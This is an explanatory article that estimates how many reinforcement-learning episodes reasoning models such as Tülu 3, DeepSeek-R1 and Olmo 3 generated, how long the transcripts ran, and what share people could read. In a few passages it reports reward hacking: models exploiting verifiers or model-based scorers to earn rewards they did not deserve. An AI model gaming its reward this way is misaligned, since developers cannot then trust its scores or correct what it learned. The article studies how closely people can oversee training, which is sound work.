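# How many episodes reasoning-model reinforcement learning uses, how long their transcripts run, and what share people could read

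## How reinforcement learning produces transcripts

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward. A training algorithm then changes the program so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Since late 2024, AI developers have relied on this method to build reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer, and agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many turns with tools such as a terminal or a web browser.

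Each attempt produces a transcript. A high score does not show how the model earned it. The model may have guessed correctly by luck or tricked the scoring program, and someone has to read the transcript to find out. The share of transcripts people can read depends on how many attempts a training run uses, how long the transcripts are and how fast people read.

### One training step

A prompt is text that sets a task, such as a maths problem or a request for code. The model responds by generating tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, which average about three quarters of an English word each. An episode is one attempt by the model at one prompt. The transcript of an episode consists of the model's reasoning and answer, plus any tool calls and their results.

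Suppose a developer has collected 40 prompts. (The numbers in this example are invented, and far smaller than in any serious run.) At the start of a training step, the software draws 4 of them, and the model makes 8 attempts at each. The attempts differ because the software picks every token by a weighted random draw, so one early word can change the rest of the working. The resulting 32 episodes form the batch for this step. A verifier, which is a program that scores episodes, gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm uses those rewards to compute one update of the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes. The next step begins with 4 other prompts and a very slightly different model.

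After 100 such steps the run has produced

4 prompts × 8 attempts × 100 steps = 3,200 episodes,

and so 3,200 transcripts. Ten steps are enough to use all 40 prompts once. One such pass through the whole set is an epoch, and this run makes ten of them, with 80 attempts at every prompt. If the average transcript has 1,000 tokens, the run has written 3.2 million tokens, or about 2.4 million words.

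In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on this kind of training, Lambert summarizes the cycle as sampling several answers to several questions, adjusting the weights towards the correct answers, and repeating the process with the same questions.

The update usually depends on comparing attempts at the same prompt. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model. Each episode *i* in a group gets an "advantage"

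A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r_i is its reward. If 3 of the 8 attempts at a prompt are right, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.484, so each right attempt gets +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The update makes the first kind of text more likely and the second kind less likely. If all 8 are right, or all 8 wrong, every difference is zero and the model has nothing to learn from the group.

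*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes software that discards groups of this last kind and draws more episodes until the batch is full. The discarded episodes also have transcripts but are not used to update the weights, so for such a run, steps multiplied by batch size gives only a lower bound on the number of transcripts.

Generating the transcripts also takes most of the computing. For its 32-billion-parameter model, the *Olmo 3* team used 20 machines to generate episodes and 8 to update the weights, and those 8 still spent three quarters of their time waiting for text.

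A model may ramble or loop without reaching an answer, so developers set a length cap, the maximum number of tokens an episode may contain before the software cuts it off. In the training of Tülu 3, an earlier open model from the same institute, a response that broke off without a proper ending received −10, while a correct answer received +10. Outsiders can use the cap to estimate the most text the model can have written, by multiplying it by the number of episodes. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) includes an experiment on competition maths problems with 64 groups of 16 attempts in each batch and a cap of 512 tokens. That makes 1,024 episodes and at most 524,288 tokens, or about 390,000 words, for each update of the weights.

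Terms vary between publications. The Tülu 3 paper uses "episodes", *Olmo 3* uses "rollouts", and the DeepSeek paper by Guo and colleagues mostly uses "outputs". NVIDIA's glossary, *Key Terminology*, uses "rollout" and "trajectory" interchangeably, and a later version defines a rollout as "one attempt and its record", which is an episode plus its transcript. Anthropic, writing about tests of finished agents, calls the attempt a "trial" and its complete record a "transcript". "Rollout" and "episode" nearly always mean the same thing. The exception is the DeepSeek paper, where "each rollout generates 8,192 outputs". A rollout there is a whole phase of generation, enough to supply 16 training steps, so reading the word in its usual sense would put the episode count off by a factor of 8,192.

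### Why the loop needs no reader

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this kind of training. Its reward function gives 10 if a program finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise.

In one of Lambert's examples, a model asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20 lists the eight primes, adds them up and puts 77 in a box. The verifier, a short text-matching routine, extracts the boxed number and compares it with the stored answer. They match, so the reward is 1. In another example, a model asked for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers writes some code, and the verifier runs it on inputs with known results (the tenth should be 55). The verifier doesn't check the working in either case, so a model that guessed 77 would score as well as one that added correctly.

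At DeepSeek, Guo and colleagues rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between designated tags. They deliberately placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning, partly because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back. The reasoning is the longest part of the transcript, but it affects the reward only through the few tokens at the transcript's end.

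Some verifiers are themselves language models. In *Olmo 3*, a symbolic-algebra program compares maths answers, test cases check code, and small functions check whether a response followed instructions about its form. Ordinary chat has no answer key, so another language model reads the response and scores it between 0 and 1. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, except that a model also grades science and maths answers. In the developers' own trials, the model grader beat a standard rule-based maths checker by 2.0 per cent on average.

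Automated checking lets developers train at scale. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that this is appealing because software can generate candidate solutions in bulk, check them and immediately use them to update the weights. If a person had to grade each of the 1,024 episodes in the batch above, the machines would be idle for most of the run.

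The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, does involve people, but less than its name suggests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked the model's outputs by preference for a dataset of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking needs at least two outputs, so the dataset covers at least 66,000 pieces of text (arithmetic). OpenAI then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. That stage ran on another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Most of the text the contractors ranked came from the model before reinforcement learning, so people saw relatively little of what it wrote during that stage.

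Preference training cannot start until people have read a good deal of output, because the reward is based on their judgements. When a verifier supplies the reward, developers can finish a run and release the model without anyone reading a transcript. Developers have been automating preference labels too. For the reward model that scored DeepSeek-R1 on helpfulness, Guo and colleagues had an earlier DeepSeek model pick the better response in each of 66,000 pairs.

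People still choose the prompts, write the verifiers and watch charts during the run. Lambert and colleagues tracked the average reward, the average response length and how far the model had drifted from its starting point, and they used test scores to choose which saved copy of the model to release. All of these are averages, and people can't tell from an average reward whether the model solved the problems or exploited a flaw in the verifier.

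*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) points out that training with verifiable rewards assumes the verifier is right. Where the verifier is wrong, the reward is only a proxy, but training optimises it anyway. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek worried most about cases where a model does the scoring. They had seen models learn to exploit such scorers, a failure known as reward hacking, so they kept the scorers out of reasoning tasks and added preference-based rewards only for the last 400 steps of the final stage of training.

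### What it means to have read a transcript

"A human read it" can mean that a person opened the transcript, read all of it, or checked whether it was right, which are very different levels of review.

Opening a transcript means bringing it up on a screen and looking at part of it, perhaps the first lines and the answer, or the places where a search found a suspicious word. This is enough to notice that the model has started mixing two languages or that a response is gibberish. Reading a transcript through means going from the first token to the last. The time this takes grows with the length of the text, so reading speeds apply mainly to this kind of work. Checking a transcript means deciding whether the answer is correct, whether the reasoning supports it and whether the episode deserved its reward. The time this takes depends on the difficulty of the task as much as on the word count.

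A famous example shows the difference between opening a transcript, reading it through and checking it. Guo and colleagues print part of an episode in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, tries to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. Partway through, the model writes "Wait, wait", announces an "aha moment" and starts again. Many people have seen this extract, so in the loose sense they have opened the transcript. They have not read it through, because the printed version has gaps and stops before the answer. Very few can have checked it, since that means solving the equation. Squaring twice gives four candidate solutions, of which only x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2 is valid. A careful checker would also notice that the fresh start, which looks like a discovery to someone skimming, repeats the earlier algebra as far as the extract runs.

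Checking only the final answer adds little, since the verifier has already done that. People add more by checking what the verifier ignores. Anthropic describes a test that the model failed under the letter of the scoring rules, although it had found a better solution for the user. Recognizing this took someone who understood the task. Scoring errors in the model's favour are more worrying in training, because the update then makes them more frequent.

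The quantity at issue can now have a definition. For a given training run,

reading share = transcripts that people read ÷ transcripts that the run produced.

The numerator counts transcripts that somebody read in full. Suppose the developer of the invented run opens 160 of its 3,200 transcripts, reads 32 of those in full and properly checks 8. The reading share is 32 / 3,200, or 1 per cent. To sound thorough, the developer could truthfully say that staff had "looked at" 5 per cent, although they had verified only 0.25 per cent.

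The denominator includes episodes that the software discarded before the update, since a person could have learned something from those too. It covers one run, normally the final run, which produced the released model. Before that, developers generate more text in development runs, the trials, comparisons and failures from which they settle on a recipe. The *Olmo 3* team ran separate trials on individual datasets and followed each over its first 500 to 1,000 steps. For its smaller model, it also generated eight attempts at every candidate prompt before training began, to remove the prompts that were too easy. Somebody who reads 32 transcripts from a final run of 3,200 has read 1 per cent of that run, and a smaller share of all the text generated in developing the model.

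## Counting the episodes of Tulu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Developers seldom print the number of transcripts a training run produced. They are more likely to print the settings of the run, and three of those are enough to work out the total:

episodes = training steps × prompts per step × attempts per prompt.

If a developer gives the size of the prompt set and the number of epochs instead, the formula becomes

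episodes = prompts in the set × epochs × attempts per prompt in each epoch.

The invented run described earlier comes to 3,200 episodes either way (100 × 4 × 8, and 40 × 10 × 8). If the two results disagree in a real report, either the reader has misunderstood a setting or the developer has left something out.

Tülu 3 (November 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) are old models by now, but their reports include most of the numbers these formulas need. Each report also contains a number that can lead a hasty reader to the wrong total.

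### Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights (8B, 70B and 405B). The last stage of training was reinforcement learning with a verifier, for which they assembled 29,946 prompts: 7,473 school-level word problems from the public dataset GSM8K, 7,500 competition problems from another public dataset, MATH, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program can check.

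Tulu 3 reports 100,000 episodes for the 8B model and 400,000 for the 70B model, so here the formula is used to find the number of steps. With 224 episodes in each 8B batch and 640 in each 70B batch, the runs had about 446 and 625 steps. Each prompt got one attempt per epoch. The evidence is that the paper calculates epochs by dividing episodes by prompts, which works only with one attempt per prompt.

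Tulu 3 gives a worked example of 100,000 / 7,473 ≈ 13 epochs. This describes the ablations, trial runs that vary one setting at a time, and assumes training on GSM8K alone. The final 8B and 70B runs used the combined set, so the 8B model went through its prompts only 3.3 times. The 70B model also went through its prompts about 13 times, because it had four times as many episodes and about four times as many prompts as the example.

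| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Published* | | | |
| Episodes listed in the settings | 100,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| Episodes per step | 224 | 640 | 1,856 |
| Prompts | 29,946 | 29,946 | 7,500 |
| Length cap (tokens) | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Computing | 8 GPUs, 65 hours | 48 GPUs, 60 hours | 256 GPUs, 46 hours |
| *Calculated here* | | | |
| Steps the settings imply | 446 | 625 | 162 |
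| Episodes actually produced | 100,000 | 400,000 | 139,200 |
| Epochs | 3.3 | 13.4 | 18.6 |
| Most tokens possible | 205 million | 819 million | 143 million |

(GPUs are the processors on which developers train these models.)

The settings table lists 300,000 episodes for the 405B model, but Lambert and colleagues write in their discussion of the run that they ran out of compute and stopped after 75 steps. They had also dropped the GSM8K problems, which the model could already solve, and the instruction prompts, which hadn't helped much in early trials. At 1,856 episodes per step, the run produced 139,200 episodes, less than half the number in the table. All of them were attempts at the 7,500 MATH problems.

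The reported timings support the smaller number. Each step took about 550 seconds to generate the batch, 25 to copy the new weights to the generating machines and 1,500 to train. At that rate, 75 steps take 43 hours, close to the reported 46. The full 162 steps would have taken about 93 hours, or 69 if generation and training had overlapped completely.

Lambert and colleagues plot the average response length as a curve, so the cap is easier to work with. A response of 2,048 tokens is about 1,500 words, and 100,000 responses of that length would total about 154 million words. The true total is probably a good deal lower, since the reward penalised responses that the cap cut off. The cap excludes the prompt. Each GSM8K prompt included the same eight worked examples, which a person would need to read only once.

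The trial runs produced far more text than the final 8B run. To choose their settings, Lambert and colleagues varied the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, trying four strengths on each of the three datasets. On GSM8K they also tried six strengths with each of two ways of setting up an auxiliary model, six with an additional reward signal, and four from a weaker starting model. That makes 34 runs if no run was used in two comparisons. At the standard 100,000 episodes each, they would have produced up to 3.4 million transcripts, compared with 100,000 in the final 8B run.

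### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek made R1-Zero from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning alone. Guo and colleagues report 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each step and 16 outputs per question:

10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5,324,800 episodes.

That is 53 times the total for the 8B Tülu model and 13 times the total for the 70B.

The transcripts were also much longer. For the first 8,200 steps the software cut responses off at 32,768 tokens, and after that at 65,536. Both the length of the responses and the model's performance jumped when the cap rose, which suggests that a fair number of responses had been hitting the old one. The two caps set a limit on the total amount of text:

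(8,200 × 512 × 32,768) + (2,200 × 512 × 65,536) ≈ 211 billion tokens.

Most responses stopped well short of the cap, so a realistic total has to be based on the average length. Guo and colleagues plot this average over the course of training and describe the model as generating "hundreds to thousands of tokens". Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated from the January 2025 preprint's version of the curve that responses averaged about 4,000 tokens over roughly 8,000 steps and reached about 8,000 tokens by the end.

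Combining that reading with the published step counts gives

(8,200 × 512 × 4,000) + (2,200 × 512 × 8,000) ≈ 25.8 billion tokens,

or about 19 billion words. The average over the whole run would then be some 4,850 tokens, or 3,600 words, per transcript. The weak point is the 8,000 tokens for the last 2,200 steps. The curve that Epoch AI read ended at about the step where the cap rose, so it would have missed most of the jump. If responses averaged 16,000 tokens after the jump, the total would be about 35 billion.

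Some independent evidence on length comes from training examples that DeepSeek later had a related model write, keeping only the correct and readable ones. The supplement to Guo and colleagues' article gives their average length as 6,094 tokens for maths, 7,436 for code and 2,739 for logic puzzles. These averages are in line with several thousand tokens for a trained reasoning model, although the filtering may have removed the longest and messiest responses. The prompts add little, averaging 122 tokens for maths and about 420 for logic.

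Training R1-Zero took approximately 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs. That is 101,376 GPU-hours, which Guo and colleagues round to 101,000 and price at $202,000, assuming a rental cost of $2 per GPU-hour. The run had 10,400 steps, which averaged about 68.5 seconds each.

### 512 outputs per step or 8,192

The total of 5.3 million depends on reading DeepSeek's "rollout" of 8,192 outputs as a phase of generation that supplies 16 steps. A reader who takes each step to be one rollout would get

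10,400 × 8,192 = 85,196,800 episodes,

which is 16 times as many.

The wording supports the smaller total. The software splits the 8,192 outputs at random into 16 minibatches of 512, which is the batch size that Guo and colleagues state for one step. In the caption to their length curve, they define a training step as a single update of the model. They also write that training lasted "a single inner epoch", meaning one pass through the 8,192 outputs. Each generation phase therefore supplied the outputs for 16 updates, and the run had 10,400 / 16 = 650 phases. Multiplying 650 by 8,192 gives 5,324,800 again. The wording is unlikely to be a mistake, because the revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), repeats it, as does the recipe for a smaller 32-billion-weight version in the supplement.

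The length of the run is a second reason to prefer 512. Under the 8,192 reading, DeepSeek's machines would have had 68.5 seconds per step to generate a new set of responses and train on them. At the time, according to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's public service produced about 50 tokens per second for each request. At that speed, an average response of 4,000 tokens takes 80 seconds, and one that reaches the 32,768-token cap takes 11 minutes. Finishing the longest response within the step would have required almost 480 tokens per second. Under the 512 reading, each generation phase and its 16 updates share about 18 minutes, which is enough time for an 11-minute response. A response at the later cap of 65,536 tokens would take 22 minutes, which is longer than that average, but phases late in the run could also have been longer than average.

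The training cost that DeepSeek reported, however, fits 85 million episodes better than 5.3 million. Soon after the model came out, Epoch AI estimated that this training used about 2 trillion tokens and cost about $1 million. It didn't know the batch size, which it called the biggest source of uncertainty, so it borrowed 1,024 questions and 64 attempts per step from an earlier DeepSeek project. The published batch turned out to be 128 times smaller. At the same cost per token, 5.3 million episodes would have cost only about $12,000, while 85 million would have cost about $200,000, almost exactly what DeepSeek reported.

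The match is probably a coincidence. Epoch AI's cost estimate assumes that the GPUs worked about as efficiently as they did when DeepSeek trained the base model on ordinary text, but reinforcement learning uses GPUs much less efficiently. DeepSeek's system generates responses, scores them and updates the weights in separate phases, and it unloads each phase's models from GPU memory before starting the next. The machines also have to wait for the longest responses after the shorter ones finish. The cost estimate could allow for a twentyfold loss of efficiency, though that would be large. It is harder to explain how a single response could be generated ten times faster than on DeepSeek's own public service.

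The number of epochs ought to settle the question, since Guo and colleagues state that 10,400 steps correspond to 1.6 epochs. Under the 512 reading the run drew 10,400 × 32 = 332,800 questions, counting repeats, which implies a set of 332,800 / 1.6 = 208,000 different questions. The supplement lists far fewer:

- 26,000 maths questions
- 17,000 programming problems, along with 8,000 bug-fixing tasks
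- 22,000 multiple-choice science questions
- 15,000 logic questions

These add up to 88,000 prompts. DeepSeek also had 66,000 general prompts and 12,000 about harmlessness, but it used those for R1 rather than R1-Zero. Including them would bring the total to only 166,000.

| | 512 new outputs per step | 8,192 new outputs per step |
|---|---|---|
| Total episodes | 5,324,800 | 85,196,800 |
| Questions drawn, with repeats | 332,800 | 5,324,800 |
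| Different questions needed for 1.6 epochs | 208,000 | 3,328,000 |
| Epochs if the set had 88,000 questions | 3.8 | 60.5 |
| Time for each 8,192 outputs | 18 minutes | 68.5 seconds |

Neither reading reproduces the 1.6 epochs. The 512 reading is off by a factor of 2.4 and the 8,192 reading by a factor of 38. The epoch formula and the supplement's question counts give 88,000 × 1.6 × 16 ≈ 2.25 million episodes, less than half of the 5.3 million.

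The simplest explanation is that R1-Zero trained on a larger set of questions than the supplement lists, perhaps an earlier version that DeepSeek had not yet filtered. This is a guess, because the supplement gives no separate count for R1-Zero. The better estimate is 5.3 million, because the number of steps and the batch size describe what the software did, and Guo and colleagues repeat them consistently. Someone who distrusts that estimate can use 2.25 million as a low figure. The 85 million figure fails both the timing test and the epoch test.

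### DeepSeek-R1

To make R1 itself, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on several thousand reasoning examples edited from R1-Zero's output, then ran a first stage of reinforcement learning. It had the resulting model generate several responses to each of a large set of prompts and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, fine-tuned on all of them, and then ran a second stage of reinforcement learning.

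Guo and colleagues report that the second stage ran for 1,700 steps with most of the same settings as the first. If the batch stayed at 512, the stage produced 1,700 × 512 = 870,400 episodes, including 204,800 from the last 400 steps, the ones with preference-based rewards.

For the first stage, Guo and colleagues give the batch size (32 questions with 16 outputs each) and the length cap (32,768 tokens) but not the number of steps or epochs, so neither formula gives a total number of episodes.

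The computing time gives a rough estimate of the number of episodes in R1's first stage. Training R1 took about 80 hours on the same 512 GPUs, enough for about 4,200 steps at R1-Zero's pace of 68.5 seconds per step. Subtracting the second stage's 1,700 steps leaves 2,500 for the first, or about 1.3 million episodes. The true number is probably lower, because R1's early steps would have been slower than R1-Zero's. R1 had already learned to write long reasoning before its reinforcement learning began, while R1-Zero started with short responses. The 80 hours may also include the fine-tuning.

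It isn't obvious which of these episodes belong to R1's final run. DeepSeek started both rounds of fine-tuning from the base model, so R1 did not inherit the weights from the first stage of reinforcement learning. It learned from that stage only through examples DeepSeek generated with the resulting model. Strictly defined, the final run is the second stage, with 870,400 episodes. Adding the first stage gives about 2.2 million, and also adding R1-Zero, whose output was used to make the earliest examples, gives about 7.5 million. Anyone who quotes the share of R1's episodes that people could read should say which total they used, because the largest is almost nine times the smallest.

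DeepSeek obtained the 600,000 examples by generating several responses per prompt and discarding the incorrect ones. These responses aren't episodes, because the model didn't receive rewards for them, but they add to the text that the project produced. The number of discarded responses isn't public. Creating the training examples took 5,000 GPU-hours, compared with 41,000 for training R1.

### Other ways to miscount

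The epoch count can mislead even when it is correct. R1-Zero trained for 1.6 epochs and the 70B Tülu model for 13.4, but each R1-Zero epoch included 16 attempts at every question. The average R1-Zero question therefore got about 26 attempts, twice as many as in the 70B Tülu run, or about 60 if R1-Zero really had only 88,000 questions. A prompt count alone is even less useful. The 8B and 70B Tülu models trained on the same 29,946 prompts, but one run produced four times as many transcripts as the other.

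Developers may also train on the same episode more than once. For the 8B Tülu model, Lambert and colleagues made four passes over each batch before generating a new one, so the software updated the weights about 1,786 times over roughly 446 batches. Multiplying updates by batch size would give 400,000 episodes, but the model wrote only 100,000. DeepSeek made only one pass over each batch for R1-Zero, so the same calculation does not overcount its episodes. For other models, estimating episodes from steps requires knowing whether a "step" means a new batch or another pass over an old one.

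Discarded episodes, like those in the training of Olmo 3, the successor to Tülu 3, lead to an undercount instead. Tülu 3 discarded very few episodes. To keep the machines busy, its software generated each new batch while training on the previous one, so each run presumably ended with one batch that was never used for training. For the 8B model, that would be 224 of 100,000 transcripts.

A released model may also come from before the end of its run. Lambert and colleagues tested the 8B model every 100 steps and the 70B model every 40, and for both they released an earlier version than the last. The released 8B model therefore learned from at most 400 steps of 224 episodes, or 89,600 episodes, and the 70B model from at most 600 steps of 640, or 384,000. For the 405B model they used the last version they had saved.

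The right total therefore depends on the question. A count of the episodes that shaped the released model should leave out those after the chosen point. The denominator of the reading share should include them, as it does discarded episodes, because a developer could learn from them whether the model began to exploit its verifier late in the run.

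## Episode counts and lengths in other open reasoning models

Lambert's *Lecture 5*, from the course that goes with his textbook, covers more than fifteen open reasoning models that followed DeepSeek-R1, from Open-Reasoner-Zero in February 2025 to a preview of DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. He calls the release of Olmo 3 the most comprehensive open documentation of how developers made a reasoning model. Lambert helped build Olmo 3, so he isn't neutral, but its report does give the steps, prompts per step and attempts per prompt for several runs.

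The table lists those runs alongside the Tülu 3 and DeepSeek totals. None of these runs used tools. Figures in italics are calculated or estimated, and the developers published the rest. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Run | Steps | Episodes per step | Episodes | Mean length (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 1,400 | *512* | *716,800* | over 10,000 | 32,768 | *over 7.2 billion* |
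| Olmo 3 32B Think | 750 | *1,024* | *768,000* | over 10,000 | 32,768 | *over 7.7 billion* |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think (the same run, continued) | 2,300 | *1,024* | *2,355,200* | over 10,000 | 32,768 | *over 23.6 billion* |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 450 | *512* | *230,400* | – | 8,192 | *under 1.9 billion* |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | 2,000 | *256* | *512,000* | – | 16,384 | *under 8.4 billion* |
| Tülu 3 8B | *446* | 224 | 100,000 | – | 2,048 | *under 205 million* |
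| Tülu 3 70B | *625* | 640 | 400,000 | – | 2,048 | *under 819 million* |
| Tülu 3 405B | 75 | 1,856 | *139,200* | – | 1,024 | *under 143 million* |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 | 512 | *5,324,800* | *about 4,850* | 32,768, later 65,536 | *about 25.8 billion* |
| DeepSeek-R1, second stage | 1,700 | *512* | *870,400* | – | – | – |

Only two developers appear here, the Allen Institute for AI and DeepSeek, so the table can't show how widely the field varies.

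### The Olmo 3 runs

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion weights. The Think models write long reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. RL-Zero is an experimental 7B model trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without fine-tuning first. *Olmo 3* reports a set of 104,869 prompts for the Think models: 30,186 instructions with checkable constraints, the same number of maths problems, 23,110 programming tasks and 21,387 general chat requests.

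The 7B Think model made 8 attempts at each of 64 prompts per step, so its 1,400 steps produced 1,400 × 64 × 8 = 716,800 episodes. The run took about 15 days, or 926 seconds per step, which is close to the 1,000 seconds per step that the team gives for a representative run.

The 32B model trained on 128 prompts per step for 750 steps, or 768,000 episodes. After releasing it, the developers continued the same run for another 21 days, reaching a total of 2,300 steps and 2,355,200 episodes, and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. They stopped because they were short of computing power, while the model was still improving, so a developer with more computing power would have had a reason to continue.

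As with Tülu 3, the number of prompts is a poor guide to these totals. The 32B model went through slightly less than one epoch in 750 steps and about 2.8 epochs, or about 22 attempts per prompt, in 2,300 steps. The RL-Zero run made 4.8 passes through a much smaller set of 13,314 prompts. The 7B Instruct run had 171,950 prompts but trained on at most 28,800 of them. Assuming a full epoch for that run would give 1,375,600 episodes, about six times the actual number.

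The totals also leave out the groups of attempts that the software discarded because all eight had earned the same reward. How many it discarded depends on the difficulty of the prompts. If each attempt at a prompt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all eight agree with probability

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

The chance of a tie is less than 1 per cent for a prompt that the model solves half the time, 43 per cent for one it solves nine times in ten, and 66 per cent for one it solves one time in twenty. The developers had removed prompts that the 7B model already solved more than 62.5 per cent of the time, but the model kept improving and many hard prompts remained. Chat prompts rarely produce a tie, because the scoring model gives fractional marks.

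Other developers may discard far more. *Olmo 3* reports that the software for DAPO, an influential 2025 training recipe, generated episodes for three times as many prompts as each batch needed, to make sure that enough groups would be usable. A run like that produces about three times as many transcripts as one would estimate from its step count and batch size.

### Checking the count against the tokens

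Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the energy that went into Olmo 3, and their figures offer a check on the episode count. They report that the trainer, the part of the system that updates the weights, processed about 18.7 billion tokens for 32B Think and about 564 million for 32B Instruct. They also report that the reasoning models' episodes averaged over 10,000 tokens. Dividing one by the other gives

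18.7 billion ÷ 10,000 = 1.87 million episodes.

This is an upper bound, because the same number of tokens makes fewer episodes if the average response is longer. No response can exceed the cap of 32,768 tokens, so there were at least 18.7 billion ÷ 32,768 ≈ 571,000 episodes. Both bounds apply only to episodes the trainer used.

The 2,355,200 episodes of the full run are above the upper bound. The 768,000 episodes of the original run are within the bounds, but they would have to average more than 24,000 tokens, and the only exact average in *Olmo 3* is 14,628. The possibilities can also be compared by computing time. The 32B run used 224 GPUs, and Morrison and colleagues put the post-training of 32B Think at 96,561 GPU-hours, nearly all of it reinforcement learning.

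| Part of the run | Steps | Episodes | Tokens per episode if the total is 18.7 billion | GPU-hours at 224 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run, about 5 days | 750 | 768,000 | 24,349 | 26,880 |
| Extension alone, 21 days | 1,550 | 1,587,200 | 11,782 | 112,896 |
| Both together | 2,300 | 2,355,200 | 7,940 | 139,776 |

The extension alone fits the reported figures best. Its episodes would average 11,782 tokens, in line with "over 10,000". Its GPU-hours are 17 per cent above the reported figure, but crashes and restarts could explain the gap. So the 18.7 billion tokens probably cover only the extension, not the first 750 steps. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and an energy count that missed some other part of the run could produce similar numbers.

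If it is right, the whole 32B run used at least 7.7 + 18.7 = 26.4 billion tokens, or about 20 billion words. The estimate for R1-Zero is almost the same, 25.8 billion tokens, although R1-Zero had more than twice as many episodes.

The developers' table of settings has no column for the 32B Instruct run. If that run had the same 230,400 episodes as the 7B Instruct run, its 564 million tokens would average about 2,450 per episode. That would mean Think used 33 times as many tokens as Instruct because it had about seven times as many episodes, which were nearly five times as long on average.

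### Why the mean, the median and the cap differ

The cap is the maximum response length the software allows, while the mean and median describe the responses the model wrote. Suppose nine responses have 1,000 tokens each and a tenth repeats itself until the software cuts it off at 32,768. The median is 1,000 tokens and the mean is 4,177. The median is a better guide to the length of a randomly chosen transcript, but calculating the total amount of text requires multiplying the mean by the number of episodes.

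Responses like the tenth are common in models that have had little training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled base models' answers to problems from AIME, an American maths competition. Of the answers, 12.2 per cent never reached a final answer and 6.7 per cent ended in repetition.

A token cap can be a poor or a fairly good substitute for the mean transcript length. Multiplying episodes by the cap overstates the amount of text by a factor of about 2.2 for Olmo 3, if its average was 14,628 tokens, and by a factor of about eight for R1-Zero. Raising a cap may also raise the mean, as it did for R1-Zero.

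Developers sometimes publish the mean in an unexpected place. The *Olmo 3* team gives its figure of 14,628 tokens while explaining why it changed the way the machines schedule their work. Under the older method, a GPU that had finished a short response sat idle until the longest one in its group was done, which wastes a share of

(longest − average) ÷ longest

of the computing. With a longest response of 32,000 tokens, that is 54 per cent. If a report gives only the waste and the maximum length, a reader can turn the formula round to find the average. The team does not specify which Olmo 3 model the 14,628 belongs to, or at what point in training, so it is a weaker basis for a total than the looser "over 10,000".

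Response lengths on a benchmark can also be a poor guide to the length of training episodes. *ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a small model with 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. Before any further training, its responses averaged 12,019 tokens on AIME 2024 and 4,636 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems that are mostly easier. As an estimate of training episode length, the AIME average could be wrong by a factor of two or three, depending on how hard the training prompts were.

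### Why transcripts grow in some runs and shrink in others

A verifier gives a correct answer the same reward however long the working is, so if longer working is right more often, the update favours it. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen to Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights that had no fine-tuning before its reinforcement learning. Over 460 training steps, its average AIME response grew from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens and its accuracy rose from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The word "Wait" appeared an average of 0.3 times per response before training and 5.7 times after.

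A small number of changed tokens caused most of the growth in response length. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the untrained model write the answers but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4 per cent of the time. The responses averaged 6,217 tokens. Each substitution affected what the untrained model wrote next, so a different word near the start could lead to a much longer solution.

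The way the update averages over tokens can also lengthen responses. In one common version, the software averages over each response separately, so a token in a 10,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token wrong answer. Training then discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. The Olmo 3 software averages over all the tokens in the batch to remove this bias.

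Removing the bias is not enough to keep responses short. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) also averaged over all tokens, and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on nearly the same maths problems as Zhang and colleagues. With no length penalty, the model's answers to AIME 2024 averaged more than 12,000 tokens after 320 steps. They capped training responses at 16,000 tokens so that fewer than 10 per cent would exceed the cap at the start.

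The two results for the same base model, 6,504 tokens and over 12,000, show how much an average depends on the test setup. Zhang and colleagues stopped every test answer at 8,192 tokens, so their average could not have reached 12,000. They also tested on four years of AIME problems instead of one.

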